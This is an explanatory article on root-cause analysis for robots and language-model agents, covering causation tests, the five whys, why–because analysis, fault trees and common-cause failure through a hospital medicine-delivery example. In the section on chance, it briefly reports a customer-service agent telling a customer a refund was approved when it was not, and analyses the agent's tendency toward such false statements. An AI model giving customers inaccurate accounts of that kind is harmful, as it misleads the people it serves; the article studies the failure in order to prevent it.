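# Root-cause analysis of failures in robots and language-model agents

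## Failures, causes and the records that robots and agents leave

Root-cause analysis works back from a failure to the conditions that produced it, so that a repair prevents the next failure and not only a repeat of the last one. Investigators use it in aviation, manufacturing, medicine and computing. *Root cause analysis (RCA)* (2015), the general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), applies the name to any systematic process for identifying the factors that contributed to an event. The aim is to change how likely the root causes are to occur or how much damage they do. The standard does not cover assigning responsibility or liability.

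The same practice applies to robots and language-model agents. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses an action such as a database query, receives the result, and chooses again until the task is finished. Some robots use such an agent as their planner.

A failure is an outcome in which the system does not do what it was required to do. The definition depends on the requirement, so a system can fail even when every part works.

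### A medicine tray on the wrong ward

Suppose a hospital has a wheeled robot that carries medicine trays and a language-model planner that decides where each tray goes. The planner looks up patients in the ward record, which the hospital's software updates once an hour. At 10:00 the record correctly lists a patient on Ward A. At 10:10 staff move her to Ward B. At 10:40 the planner looks her up, finds her listed on Ward A, and writes a plan to take her tray there.

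A separate program, the plan checker, compares the destination with the patient's ward before the robot sets off. The checker reads the same record, finds Ward A, and approves the plan. The robot drives to Ward A without trouble. A scan on arrival, matching the tray to the patient's wristband, would have exposed the mistake, but the scan is optional and does not happen on this run. At 10:50 the robot leaves the tray and its software closes the task as delivered. The 11:00 update changes the record to Ward B. At 11:20 a nurse on Ward B calls to ask where the medicine is.

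### Kinds of cause

The **proximate cause** is the event or condition that led directly to the failure, in this case a plan that named Ward A. A **contributing factor** made the failure possible or more likely but was not enough to cause it alone. The skipped scan is a contributing factor because skipping it does no harm when the tray is in the right place.

A **root cause** is a cause far enough back in the chain of events that changing it would prevent this failure and others like it. A failure may have several. The candidates here are the hourly update, which leaves a wrong entry for any patient who moves between updates, the design that has the planner and checker rely on the same record, and the rule that makes the scan optional. All three are **systemic causes**, which are root causes that lie in the design, process or organisation rather than in a single component or person. A defective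 wheel sensor that keeps steering one robot off course would be a root cause but not a systemic one, though asking how it passed inspection might reveal a systemic cause.

Investigation reports may use other definitions of these terms. NASA (2017), in edition B of its rules for investigating mishaps, reserves "root cause" for organisational factors such as budgets, policies and management decisions, which makes it a systemic cause in the terms above. NASA places an "intermediate cause" between the root and proximate causes. In the hospital example, this would be the out-of-date entry. NASA also defines a contributing factor more narrowly, as something whose removal would not by itself have prevented the event. The skipped scan does not qualify, because a scan would have stopped the handover. These definitions come from an old edition. According to NASA's *Mishap Program Highlights 2024 Milestones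 and Improvements* (2025), a team was by then finishing edition E.

### The but-for test

Most of these definitions rest on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Lawyers call the basic version the but-for test. Under this test, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, a defendant's act does not count as a cause if the victim would have suffered the same harm without it.

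The planner would have chosen Ward B if the record had been current. The checker would have rejected the plan if it had its own current source, and the robot would not have left the tray if it had done a scan. Each of these three problems was necessary for the failure, and they were sufficient only together, so there is no point in arguing over which one was *the* cause.

The but-for test fails when two causes are each sufficient. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) gives the example of a firing squad in which two bullets strike a man at the same moment, one through the heart and one through the brain. He would still have died from either shot alone, so by this test neither shot killed him. Anglo-American courts reject this result and hold both culpable parties liable. An engineer can make the same mistake with a robot that will not move because its battery is dead and its motor controller has burnt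 out. She replaces the battery, sees no change, and rules out the battery. Then she puts the old battery back, replaces the controller, sees no change, and rules out the controller too.

The best-known fix is the NESS test, which *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* credits to a 1985 article by Richard Wright, who built on Hart, Honoré and Mackie. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition *c* is a cause of an outcome *e* if some set of conditions, all actually present and including *c*, is sufficient for *e* but would not be sufficient without *c*. The dead battery passes the test because it and the lack of any other power supply are together enough to keep the robot still, while the lack of another supply would not be enough alone. The burnt-out controller passes in the same way. In the workshop, this means testing each suspect part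 after repairing the other suspects.

A related difficulty is pre-emption, in which one sufficient cause acts before another can. For example, a robot's battery may die in the corridor before the robot reaches the lift, where a faulty door sensor would have stopped it anyway. The law attaches liability to the cause that acted and ignores the one it pre-empted, but an investigator should look for both. NASA's category for the pre-empted cause is the "observation", which covers anything that did not contribute to the mishap under investigation but could cause one if left uncorrected.

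### Where to stop

Each cause of a failure has causes of its own. The ward record updates hourly because somebody chose that interval, perhaps because an old database could not handle more frequent updates, and the hospital kept the old database because a new one cost too much. Nothing in the events determines where this chain ends. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that the causes people identify after an accident depend on a pragmatic rule for when to stop the analysis.

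NASA's rule is to continue the analysis until it reaches organisational factors or the data run out. Its training slides warn against the common habit of stopping once investigators have found the part or person that failed and the immediate cause, because the underlying causes then go on producing similar mishaps.

Thrusters on Boeing's Starliner spacecraft failed on both of its uncrewed test flights, and the crewed flight that followed in 2024 had more trouble. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, said that the earlier inquiries had "stopped short of the proximate or the direct cause", applied a fix, or accepted an unexplained anomaly. A later independent investigation named three root causes. One was NASA's hands-off management of Boeing, which left the agency without the knowledge it needed to certify the craft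 with confidence. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* reported that the search for the technical root cause was still going on when the findings came out. An inquiry can therefore identify organisational causes before it has explained the hardware failure, so finding them does not prove that the inquiry is complete.

An investigation can reasonably stop at the furthest condition that someone who will act on the findings can change, provided that the change would also block similar failures. The stopping point then depends on who is investigating. The robot's manufacturer cannot make the hospital update its records more often, but it can give the checker a different source. The hospital can shorten the interval between updates or make the scan compulsory. Two careful investigations of the same delivery could therefore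 find different root causes and both be right. The risk is that investigators will choose a condition because it is easy to change. For example, they could add a line to the planner's instructions telling it to be careful about wards, but the record would still be up to an hour old.

### Where a fault can lie

A robot runs in a loop. Its sensors take measurements, and state estimation turns these into an estimate of where the robot is and what surrounds it. Planning selects a goal and a route, control converts the route into motor commands, and the hardware moves. People nearby are part of the system because they load trays, press buttons and walk in front of the robot.

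An agent works in a loop, and at each step the model generates text from a prompt and from memory. The prompt contains the instructions and the material for the task, and memory contains notes from earlier steps or runs. The model can call programs, known as tools, and permissions limit what those tools may read or change. Other agents may send messages or take over subtasks. A checker tests a plan or an answer before it takes effect.

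| Part | Example of a fault | Record to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Dirt on a laser scanner hides an obstacle | Raw sensor log, video |
| State estimation | The robot's estimated position is one corridor off | Position estimates, set against video |
| Planning | The route leads through a locked door | The plan, the goal and the map version |
| Control | The robot overshoots a turn | Motor commands beside measured motion |
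| Hardware | A worn wheel slips | Motor currents, error codes, maintenance history |
| People nearby | Someone parks a bed across the lift door | Video, witness accounts |
| Model | The model misreads an instruction | Full output, model version and settings |
| Prompt | The instructions omit a case | The exact text that the model received |
| Memory | An old note passes for a current one | Memory contents at each step |
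| Tools | A query returns out-of-date data | Each call and its result, with times |
| Permissions | An agent can alter a file it should only read | Settings at the time of the run, access logs |
| Other agents | One agent passes on a wrong assumption | Messages, with sender and time |
| Checker | The checker relies on the planner's own data | The checker's inputs and verdict |

The delivery robot combines physical parts with a language-model agent. Its motors and sensors worked correctly, so an investigation that examined only the hardware would find no fault.

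### What the records leave out

The main evidence for a robot failure is a log of timestamped messages, with video if someone kept it. Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues (2022) describe a prototype "black box" in *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments*, modelled on the aircraft flight recorder and built for robots that move beds and trolleys around a hospital. It is a small separate computer that records messages from several sources on the robot in one format.

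Such a device can lose information at several points. Its filters can discard readings that show no significant change, and some filters may also remove a slow drift. Some messages have no timestamp, so the recorder adds its local time, which can confuse the order of events that happened close together. Camera images need far more space than other data, and the space available determines how soon new data overwrite old. Parts of the hospital would have no network coverage, and the robots were to copy their data to a central server only after finishing a mission and returning to charge, so if a robot breaks down during a mission, the best evidence may still be on board.

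An agent's main record is its **trajectory**, the ordered log of its observations, reasoning, messages and actions in one run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) says each step contains the model's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and what the environment returned. Many failures are visible only in the trajectory. But raw logs are flat text in no standard format, and a long run can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them irrelevant to the failure. The written reasoning is itself an output of the model and may not reflect what actually produced the action.

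Neither kind of log necessarily includes the configuration, meaning the software versions, thresholds, prompt and permissions. If a supplier updates the model after the failure and nobody noted the old version, the investigator will be examining a different system. The outside world also changes. The planner queried the ward record at 10:40 and got a misleading entry, which was replaced at 11:00. By 11:30 the record correctly lists the patient on Ward B, so the planner's choice looks inexplicable. The misleading entry survives only in the trajectory, as the result of that query.

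### Why tracing is hard even with good records

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same agent can pass a test and then fail it with nothing changed. Huo and colleagues point out that a developer looking at one failure may be unable to tell whether it came from a real defect, chance in sampling, a condition in the environment, or some mixture of these. The randomness also weakens the but-for test. If an agent fails on 30% of its runs, a single rerun after a fix that does nothing will still succeed 70% of the time. The developer therefore has to test whether the fix lowers the failure rate, which takes more than one rerun.

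A conventional program often halts close to the fault with an error message, but an agent can produce a **silent failure**, a failed run that raises no error and ends with a normal-looking answer. Robots can also fail silently. One monitor that Mitrevski and colleagues describe checks whether a laser scanner is still publishing messages, but it would miss a scanner that publishes wrong distances on schedule. In the hospital, the software closed the task as delivered, and there might have been no investigation if the nurse hadn't called.

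Errors can also become visible long after they occur. According to Huo and colleagues, in a run of 50 to 200 steps, a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many later decisions have been based on it. Reading only the last few steps will not reveal it. In the hospital case, the mistake occurred at 10:40, when the planner took Ward A from the record, and it became apparent forty minutes later on a different ward. Every log entry in between matches what a successful delivery to Ward A would have left.

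## Asking why repeatedly

The simplest way to work back from a failure is to ask why it happened, then ask why about each answer. This technique, the five whys, comes from Toyota. Taiichi Ohno, the chief architect of the company's production system, described it in his book *Toyota Production System*. *The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) quotes him as calling it the basis of Toyota's scientific approach.

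In Ohno's example, a machine stopped because an overload blew its fuse. The overload occurred because a bearing had too little lubricant. The lubrication pump was not delivering enough because its shaft had worn, and the shaft had worn because the pump had no strainer and metal scrap got in. Miller's *The Toyota Production System by Taiichi Ohno, Chapter 2 Pt.1* explains that someone who stopped asking too early would replace the fuse or the pump's rotor, and neither repair would last.

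Many people credit Sakichi Toyoda, Toyota's founder, with inventing the five whys. But *The Secrets of Isao Kato* (2020), a white paper from the training provider TWI Institute, quotes a Toyota trainer who says he proposed the technique to Ohno. The paper's only evidence is the trainer's recollection.

The five in "5 Whys" has no special meaning. In *Even Ohno’s Classic “5 Whys” Example Deserves Another Why* (Lean Blog, 2026), Mark Graban counts seven whys in Ohno's example, because the first and last answers each combine two steps.

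### The procedure, worked on the delivery robot

The investigator writes the failure down as a specific observation, asks why it happened, and looks for evidence that the answer is true. She then does the same for that answer, and stops at a cause that somebody can change to prevent similar failures.

In the hospital example, the failure is that at 10:50 the robot left a tray on Ward A for a patient who was on Ward B.

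| Question | Answer | Where to find the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the robot leave the tray on Ward A? | The plan named Ward A | The plan, and the robot's position log |
| Why did the plan name Ward A? | The ward record listed the patient there at 10:40 | The query result in the trajectory |
| Why did the record list her there? | She moved at 10:10, after the 10:00 update | Ward staff, and the record's update times |
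| Why had the record not changed since? | The hospital's software updates it once an hour | The software's settings |

The chain ends after four whys, at an out-of-date record. The fifth would be why the record is updated only hourly. An old database is a plausible reason, but that is a guess until someone asks the staff who run the system. The hospital can shorten the interval without knowing the reason. The entry in this case was wrong for 50 minutes, and with updates every five minutes it would have been wrong for five at most.

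This chain explains why the plan was wrong, but not why a wrong plan led to a wrong delivery. Explaining that requires a second branch, which starts by asking why nothing stopped the error.

The checker approved the plan because it reads the same record as the planner, and it reads that record because its designers gave it no other source. Such a checker cannot detect an error in the record, however often the record is updated. The wristband scan was skipped because the hospital's rule makes it optional. The investigator has to ask the hospital why it wrote the rule that way, because no log will contain the reason.

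This branch leads to different corrective actions, namely a separate source for the checker and a compulsory scan. The scan would also catch failures unrelated to the record, such as a tray loaded for the wrong patient.

The investigator might also ask why nobody noticed until 11:20. The software had closed the task as delivered, so no one was looking for the tray. This explains only the delay. A better rule for closing tasks would have got the patient her medicine sooner, but the tray would still have gone to Ward A.

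### Criticisms

The procedure did not tell the investigator to follow that second branch, which is the main complaint against the five whys. Card, who writes about safety in health care, gives the example of a patient who receives another patient's medicine. One team might find that nobody checked the patient's wristband because it was missing, that it was missing because the ward's printer had broken, and that the printer had broken because of a label jam, which they blame on poor product design. Another team might find that two patients with similar names shared a room because a norovirus outbreak had left too few nurses to separate them, and that the virus had spread because staff skipped time-consuming infection control in a culture of just getting the job done.

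Both chains are reasonable, but they lead to different repairs. Card's full diagram of the incident has 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors, and a single chain ends at only one of those factors or causes. Card concludes from a constructed case that two teams working independently are unlikely to reach the same result. He did not measure this with real teams, but the delivery robot example, with its three defensible root causes, supports his conclusion.

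Card also objects to the assumption that the last answer in the chain is the best place to act. If nobody could give medicine without checking a wristband, it would not matter why the printer jammed. On the delivery robot, requiring the scan acts closer to the failure than changing the update interval does, and it blocks more kinds of error.

Stopping after an arbitrary number of whys can also end the inquiry too soon. Graban notes that Ohno stopped at the missing strainer without asking why it was missing. Graban kept asking why in a version of the story where a robot is missing a filter. A worker had taken the filter to repair another robot because the stockroom had run out, which happened because the reorder level was too low. Replacing the filter alone would have left the next worker with the same reason to take it.

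Teruyuki Minoura, a Toyota executive who had worked under Ohno, complained about the quality of trainees' answers to why-questions. *Teruyuki Minoura (Toyota Exec) Talks About Problems with 5-Whys* (Paradies, 2007) preserves his remarks from a Toyota web page that has since disappeared. When he asked trainees why, they would "reel off five causes as quick as a flash by deduction". He would then ask five whys about each cause and get so many that nobody could tell which mattered. He thought only observation on the spot could answer a why-question. But he blamed a lack of practical training, so he was criticizing how people use the method, not arguing against using it.

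The remaining objection is that asking "why" tends to turn into asking "who". In Kitchen Soap's *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)*, the software engineer John Allspaw criticizes an example in which a server failed because an engineer misused an obscure subsystem. The engineer misused it because he did not know how it worked, and he did not know because his manager had not trained him properly. Allspaw admits that the example is a straw man, but people in his field often repeat it. He would instead ask "how", and have the people involved describe what they saw, what they expected and what options they thought they had.

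On the ward, asking "Why did nobody scan the wristband?" encourages people to name someone, while asking "How do you usually take a tray from the robot?" might reveal that the robot never prompts anyone for a scan. One commenter on Allspaw's post replied that an organisation with a habit of blaming people will blame them just as easily after asking "how", which seems right. Protecting the people who answer probably matters more than the choice of word. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes how airlines and other safety-critical organisations usually keep what staff tell safety investigators out of disciplinary proceedings, so that staff will speak openly.

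### The case for using it anyway

The five whys needs no software or statistics, and a team can do it in one meeting. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement recommends it in *5 Whys* because people tend to jump to a solution before they understand the problem, and often mistake another symptom for the cause. Even Card, who wants investigators to abandon the method, thinks it can teach students to look past the first answer.

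An easy method can also seem more effective than it is. Another commenter on Allspaw's post, a root-cause investigator with 15 years' experience, observed that many failures would not have recurred anyway. When a failure does not recur, the team credits its five whys, which may have done nothing to reduce the risk.

In 2016, Card listed the National Health Service among the promoters of the five whys. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) describes the result as a very superficial review and rules the method out as a key technique for investigating patient-safety incidents in complex systems. That leaves it for simple problems, but Paradies asks how anyone knows that a problem is simple before solving it. Paradies sells a competing method, but the question is still valid. It is sensible to use the five whys as a first pass, after which the investigator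 goes back to each answer and asks what else had to be true.

### Why–because analysis

Why–because analysis turns that last step into a rule. A research group at Bielefeld University in Germany developed it for accidents in aviation, rail and other fields. The analyst draws a graph in which each node is a factor, meaning an event or a state, and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Sanders, in *Why-Because Analysis*, sets out two tests:

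- **The counterfactual test** applies to each arrow. If the cause had not occurred, could the effect have occurred? If the answer is no, the cause is a "necessary causal factor" and the arrow stays.
- **The causal sufficiency test** applies to each node that has causes. If all the listed causes are present, does the effect necessarily occur? If the answer is no, a cause is missing.

If an effect *E* has listed causes *C₁* to *Cₙ*, removing any one *Cᵢ* must remove *E*, and all of them together must guarantee *E*. If every small part of the graph passes both tests, the whole graph passes, so an analyst can check a large accident one part at a time.

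Suppose the analyst of the misplaced tray lists only one cause, the plan that named Ward A. This cause passes the counterfactual test, because the robot would have gone to Ward B if the plan had named it. It fails the sufficiency test, because the checker could have rejected the plan. The analyst adds the checker's approval, but the test fails again because a scan could still have exposed the mistake. The analyst cannot finish the graph without the second branch, whereas with the five whys, someone had to think to include it.

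*Checking and Comparison of WB-Graphs* (Ladkin, 2005) allows something that did not happen into the graph only if a rule or procedure would normally have made it happen. Otherwise an analyst could list endless things that nobody did. Since the scan is optional, "nobody scanned the wristband" does not qualify. The analyst has to enter the rule that let the robot hand over a tray without a scan, which directs attention to the design and away from whoever was on the ward. However, that rule does not strictly guarantee the failure, because someone might have scanned the wristband anyway.

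The counterfactual test has the same weakness as the but-for test. In the robot with a dead battery and a burnt-out motor controller, neither fault passes, because either one alone would keep the robot still. The sufficiency test at least exposes the problem, because without those two faults the graph contains nothing that would keep the robot still. A fault tree can show such alternatives with a logic gate.

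The Bielefeld group says that different analysts will reach much the same graph. Ladkin checked this by comparing graphs by two students in their first semester of a course on the method. Both worked from a newspaper article about a satellite-guided bomb that killed American soldiers in Afghanistan in 2001. A controller had changed the battery in his positioning device without realising that it would then display his own location, and those coordinates went to the bomber. The graphs had 18 and 19 nodes, and 12 of them clearly matched. Ladkin then standardised the wording, removed nodes where one student had traced the causes further back than the other, and corrected mistakes. For example, one student had listed the soldiers' ignorance as a cause of the device's calculation, but it explains only why they sent the result, since the device would have made the same calculation whatever they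 knew. After these changes the graphs were almost the same, though two discrepancies were not fully resolved.

This support is modest because it comes from one pair of graphs, and an expert who helped create the method made the corrections. It does show that a reviewer can find a specific causal mistake in a written graph, which is difficult in a chain of plausible sentences. The exercise also shows that the method doesn't solve the old problem of where to stop, since it has no rule for this.

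The other drawback is the amount of work. According to *An Example of Why-Because Analysis*, analysts typically run 2 to 10 counterfactual tests for every fact on their initial list, so 20 facts would need 40 to 200 tests. A formal proof procedure can also check the finished graph, but RVS, the Bielefeld group, says that most users do not feel they need it.

### When the chain ends at chance

Both methods work poorly when one cause is the randomness in a language model's output. tianpan.co's *The Postmortem With No Root Cause* describes a customer-service agent that told a customer the company had approved a refund when it had not. When engineers replay the recorded run, the agent answers correctly nine times out of ten. The chain of whys is short. The agent gave the wrong answer because the model generated an approval, and the model did so because it sampled words to that effect from a probability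 distribution that allowed them. The post concludes that there is no root cause in the usual sense.

"The model happened to produce it" cannot explain why an output was wrong, because the same is true of the model's correct outputs. Ladkin calls stopping at pilot error the most notorious stopping rule in accident analysis, and stopping at the model's sampling is the equivalent for agents.

The solution, which the post also recommends, is to explain the rate of such outputs instead of the single output. Let *F* be a false approval and *s* the situation the model was in, including its instructions, the customer's record and the results from its tools. The question is then why P(*F* | *s*), the probability of a false approval in that situation, was about one in ten and not one in a thousand. A condition counts as a cause if changing it lowers that probability.

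The post suggests several such conditions for the refund agent. The customer's record was ambiguous. The instructions never said that the agent had no authority to approve refunds. The tool that checks eligibility returned its result before the tool that checks authorisation, so the model received "eligible" without "not yet authorised". Each of these conditions can be changed, but it would take experiments to show whether they raise the rate, and by how much, and the post reports none.

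The tests in why–because analysis also become questions of degree. Clarifying the record might prevent most false approvals but not all, and an ambiguous record does not always lead to one.

Even at a rate of 0.3%, 10,000 conversations of this kind would produce about 30 false approvals. The investigator should also ask why nothing stopped the agent from announcing a refund that the payment system had not approved, and the answer does not involve randomness.

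Before blaming chance for a failure, an investigator can rerun the system on the same input to see whether the result changes. The delivery robot's planner read an entry for Ward A and wrote Ward A, as it would have done on almost any run. Repeated runs would have shown that the fault lay in the information, not in the sampling.

### Five whys as a reviewer of agents

Language models are also starting to be used to investigate failures, and they have the same fault that Minoura complained of. A model asked why something happened will usually give a fluent answer whether or not it has evidence. In *Five Whys as an Epistemic-Honesty Scaffold for Multi-Agent LLM Analysis*, Ochi and Uchiyama (2026) used data from Toyota to test whether repeated why-questions could expose unsupported answers.

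The system is a team of agents that analyses a series of measurements over several rounds. Some agents propose and run analyses, another collects the findings into a graph of claims, and another writes the final report. An added reviewer, also a language model, sees only the team's main conclusion and the earlier questions and answers, not the data. In each round, for up to eight rounds, it asks one question about the mechanism behind a claim and where in the data the evidence is. The comparison was the same team without the reviewer, run from the same random seed and for the same number of analysis steps.

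The main test used several years of power readings from a coating process. The data left out the factors that drive power use there, such as production schedules and operators' activity, so the correct answer was that the cause could not be determined from the data. In the run that Ochi and Uchiyama describe in detail, the team with the reviewer proposed three explanations for a decline in power use: outside temperature, an abrupt change on a particular date, and a switch of operating mode. When questioned, it ran new tests, withdrew all three explanations, and reported that the cause lay outside the data. The team without the reviewer recommended changing how operating modes were scheduled, but conceded that it would need more logs to validate the idea.

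They also counted "contested" claims. Each claim *a* has a grounding score *g(a)* between 0 and 1 for the evidence behind it, and a validity score

*v(a)* = *g(a)* / (1 + sum of *v(b)* over every claim *b* that contradicts or replaces *a*).

A claim is contested when its validity *v(a)* is below its grounding *g(a)*. For example, the validity of a claim with a grounding of 1 and one opponent of validity 1 falls to 0.5. On the power data, more contested claims should mean that the team leaves rival explanations open instead of settling on one. The analysts and reviewers were Claude Haiku 4.5, a mid-tier model, and Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger one. The table gives the mean count over three seeds, with each seed's count in brackets.

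| Analysts | Reviewer | Data | Contested claims without reviewer | With reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Opus | Power use | 5.3 (9, 4, 3) | 9.7 (13, 2, 14) |
| Opus | Haiku | Power use | 15.0 (17, 15, 13) | 19.7 (23, 25, 11) |
| Haiku | Haiku | Power use | 10.3 (18, 11, 2) | 13.0 (34, 5, 0) |
| Opus | Opus | Power use | 9.3 (8, 9, 11) | 9.3 (8, 9, 11) |
| Haiku | Opus | Airline passengers | 7.0 (7, 2, 12) | 3.7 (0, 0, 11) |

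The reviewer reduced the disagreement on the airline data. These data are a public series with an obvious trend and seasonal cycle, so the team could find an explanation in the numbers. On the power data, the mean rose in three of the four pairings. In the fourth, with Opus in both roles, the team reached the right verdict without help.

The individual runs are much less convincing than the means. In the three pairings where the mean rose, the count went up for five seeds and down for four. Ochi and Uchiyama acknowledge this variation and rely mainly on the detailed run.

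That run has weaknesses too. The reviewer's instructions state that the cause of such a series often lies outside the data, and direct it to say so once the alternatives have failed. One of its questions was whether any scheduling feature matched the decline "or must you concede" that none existed, which is close to supplying the answer. Nobody knows the true cause of the decline, so the team may have withdrawn a correct explanation. Ochi and Uchiyama also did not try a different sceptical prompt, so a plain demand for evidence might have worked as well as the five whys.

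## Fault trees

A fault tree starts from a kind of failure, such as a robot leaving a tray on the wrong ward, and sets out every credible combination of events that could produce it. Engineers can draw one before anything goes wrong, whereas a why–because graph explains one accident that has already happened.

Bell Laboratories introduced fault tree analysis in 1962 and Boeing turned it into a practical tool, according to *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). NASA was slower to adopt it. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) write in NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back, which discouraged NASA from making such calculations until the Challenger accident in 1986. NASA's handbook updates the *Fault Tree Handbook*, which Vesely,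 Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### Events and gates

The **top event** of a fault tree is the failure under study. The **basic events** at the bottom are the ones the analyst does not break down further. Gates connect the levels. The output of an **AND gate** occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an **OR gate** occurs if at least one does.

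Vesely and colleagues warn that the inputs to an OR gate are more specific versions of its output, not causes of it. For example, "someone left the valve closed" is a more specific version of "the valve is closed". The inputs to an AND gate together cause its output. If an analyst finds a cause-and-effect step at an OR gate, an AND gate is probably missing.

The analyst works down from the top event, asking for the immediate causes at each step. Under NASA's "No Miracles" rule, if a part would pass the problem along by working normally, the analyst assumes that it works normally. The delivery tree therefore has no branch in which a flat battery happens to stop the robot on its way to Ward A. If a part would block the problem by working normally, the tree must include whatever defeats that part, under an AND gate. This rule adds the checker and the wristband scan, which the first chain of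 five whys left out.

The tree for the misplaced tray looks like this:

- **The robot leaves a tray on the wrong ward** (AND)
  - The planner names the wrong ward (OR)
    - *R*: the ward record is out of date
    - *M*: the planner misreads a correct record
  - The checker approves the wrong ward (OR)
    - *R*: the ward record is out of date
    - *C*: the checker misses a misreading
  - *W*: the arrival scan fails to stop the robot

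*R* appears twice because the planner and the checker read the same record. *W* occurs if nobody does the scan, or if somebody does it but doesn't stop the handover.

### Minimal cut sets

A **minimal cut set** is a smallest set of basic events that together are enough to cause the top event. To find these sets, the analyst writes the tree as an equation in which "+" means "or" and "·" means "and":

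*T* = (*R* + *M*) · (*R* + *C*) · *W*

The first two brackets multiply out to *R*·*R* + *R*·*C* + *M*·*R* + *M*·*C*. The first term is just *R*. The next two add nothing, because each of them requires *R*, and *R* is already enough without *C* or *M*. That leaves:

*T* = (*R* + *M*·*C*) · *W* = *R*·*W* + *M*·*C*·*W*

The tree therefore has two minimal cut sets, {*R*, *W*} and {*M*, *C*, *W*}. After a failure, each set is a hypothesis that an investigator can test against the logs. In the hospital case, the trajectory rules out the second set, because the query returned Ward A and the planner copied it correctly.

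A fault tree can easily represent the robot with a dead battery and a burnt-out motor controller, a case the but-for test could not handle. The two faults sit under an OR gate, and each is a cut set by itself, so the engineer can see that she has to repair both.

The size of a cut set is the number of things that have to go wrong together. If every basic event has a probability of about one in a thousand, a cut set of size one has a probability of about 10⁻³, size two about 10⁻⁶ and size three about 10⁻⁹. Some design standards therefore require that no single failure can bring down the system, which means no cut sets of size one. The delivery robot meets that standard. But size is only a rough guide to probability, because some basic events, such as a person skipping an optional scan, are common.

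Analyzing a big fault tree requires software. Vesely and colleagues mention one with 299 basic events and more than 64 million cut sets. Analysts often compute only the cut sets with one, two or three events.

### Putting numbers on the tree

Two formulas from probability theory cover the two gates:

- OR: *P*(*A* or *B*) = *P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*) − *P*(*A* and *B*)
- AND: *P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* | *A*), where *P*(*B* | *A*) is the probability of *B* when *A* has occurred

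For rare events, the last term of the OR formula is tiny, so analysts usually leave it out and add the probabilities. This slightly overstates the risk.

The serious mistakes happen when analysts apply the AND formula. If *A* and *B* are independent, *P*(*B* | *A*) equals *P*(*B*) and the analyst can multiply the two probabilities. If *B* always follows from *A*, then *P*(*B* | *A*) is 1 and the result is *P*(*A*), so requiring the second event gives no protection.

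Suppose that the events in the delivery tree have these probabilities:

| Event | Probability per delivery |
|---|---|
| *R*: the record is out of date | 0.002 |
| *M*: the planner misreads a correct record | 0.001 |
| *C*: the checker misses a misreading, when there is one | 0.1 |
| *W*: the arrival scan fails to stop the robot, when the ward is wrong | 0.05 |

The checker always misses an out-of-date record, so *R* needs no further factor for the checker. The probability of a misplaced tray is

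*P*(*T*) = (0.002 + 0.001 × 0.1) × 0.05 = 0.000105,

or about one in 9,500 deliveries. The addition is exact here, because *M* requires a correct record and so cannot occur together with *R*.

Now suppose that an engineer tests the checker on plans with misread wards. It catches nine out of ten, so she enters 0.1 as its chance of missing any error and treats it as independent of the planner. Her result is

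(0.002 + 0.001) × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.000015,

or about one in 67,000, which is seven times too low. The cut sets show where the difference comes from.

| Source of the error | Cut set with an independent checker | Probability | Actual cut set | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date record | {*R*, *C*, *W*} | 0.00001 | {*R*, *W*} | 0.0001 |
| Misreading | {*M*, *C*, *W*} | 0.000005 | {*M*, *C*, *W*} | 0.000005 |
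| Total | | 0.000015 | | 0.000105 |

Only the scan protects against an out-of-date record causing a misplaced tray, because the checker uses the same record. Her tree includes the checker as a second layer of protection, so it predicts one or two misplaced trays in 100,000 deliveries, when the hospital should expect about ten.

Careless labels can produce the same kind of error. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that if one event has two names, the software will count a single failure as a double one. For example, if an analyst labels the same event "ward record out of date" in the planner's branch and "patient data stale" in the checker's branch, the calculation will treat it as two independent failures.

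### Common-cause failure

A **common-cause failure** occurs when several supposedly separate parts fail for the same reason. NASA's examples include check valves installed backwards and a maintenance error that leaves several valves in the wrong position.

The **beta-factor model** is the usual way to estimate the effect of common-cause failures. Let *p* be the probability that one part fails, and let *β* be the fraction of its failures that come from a cause that also disables the other parts. The probability that all the parts fail from a common cause is *βp*, however many parts there are.

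Stamatelatos and colleagues work through a case with three redundant parts, each with a 0.001 probability of failing. If the parts fail independently, the probability that all three fail is 0.001³, or one in a billion. If 1% of failures have a common cause, the probability is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. Adding a fourth part of the same kind would make the first probability a thousand times smaller but would not change the second.

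In the delivery example, the planner names the wrong ward with probability 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.003. The shared record accounts for 0.002 of that, so *β* is two-thirds. The planner and checker are then both wrong with probability

(2/3 × 0.003) + (1/3 × 0.003 × 0.1) = 0.0021,

which matches the bracket in the earlier calculation. A value of two-thirds is enormous beside NASA's 1%, because here the designers built the sharing in.

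The beta factor is meant for identical parts and for shared causes that nobody has listed. A shared cause that the analyst knows about should have its own place in the tree, as *R* does. A beta factor can then cover any other causes the parts might share. For instance, a planner and a checker that used the same language model might both misread the same confusing entry, and only measurement would show how often.

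To find shared causes, Vesely and colleagues suggest labelling every basic event with details such as the part's manufacturer, location and sensitivity to heat. A program then searches for cut sets whose events all share a label. For an agent, sensible labels would be the data source, the model version and the prompt.

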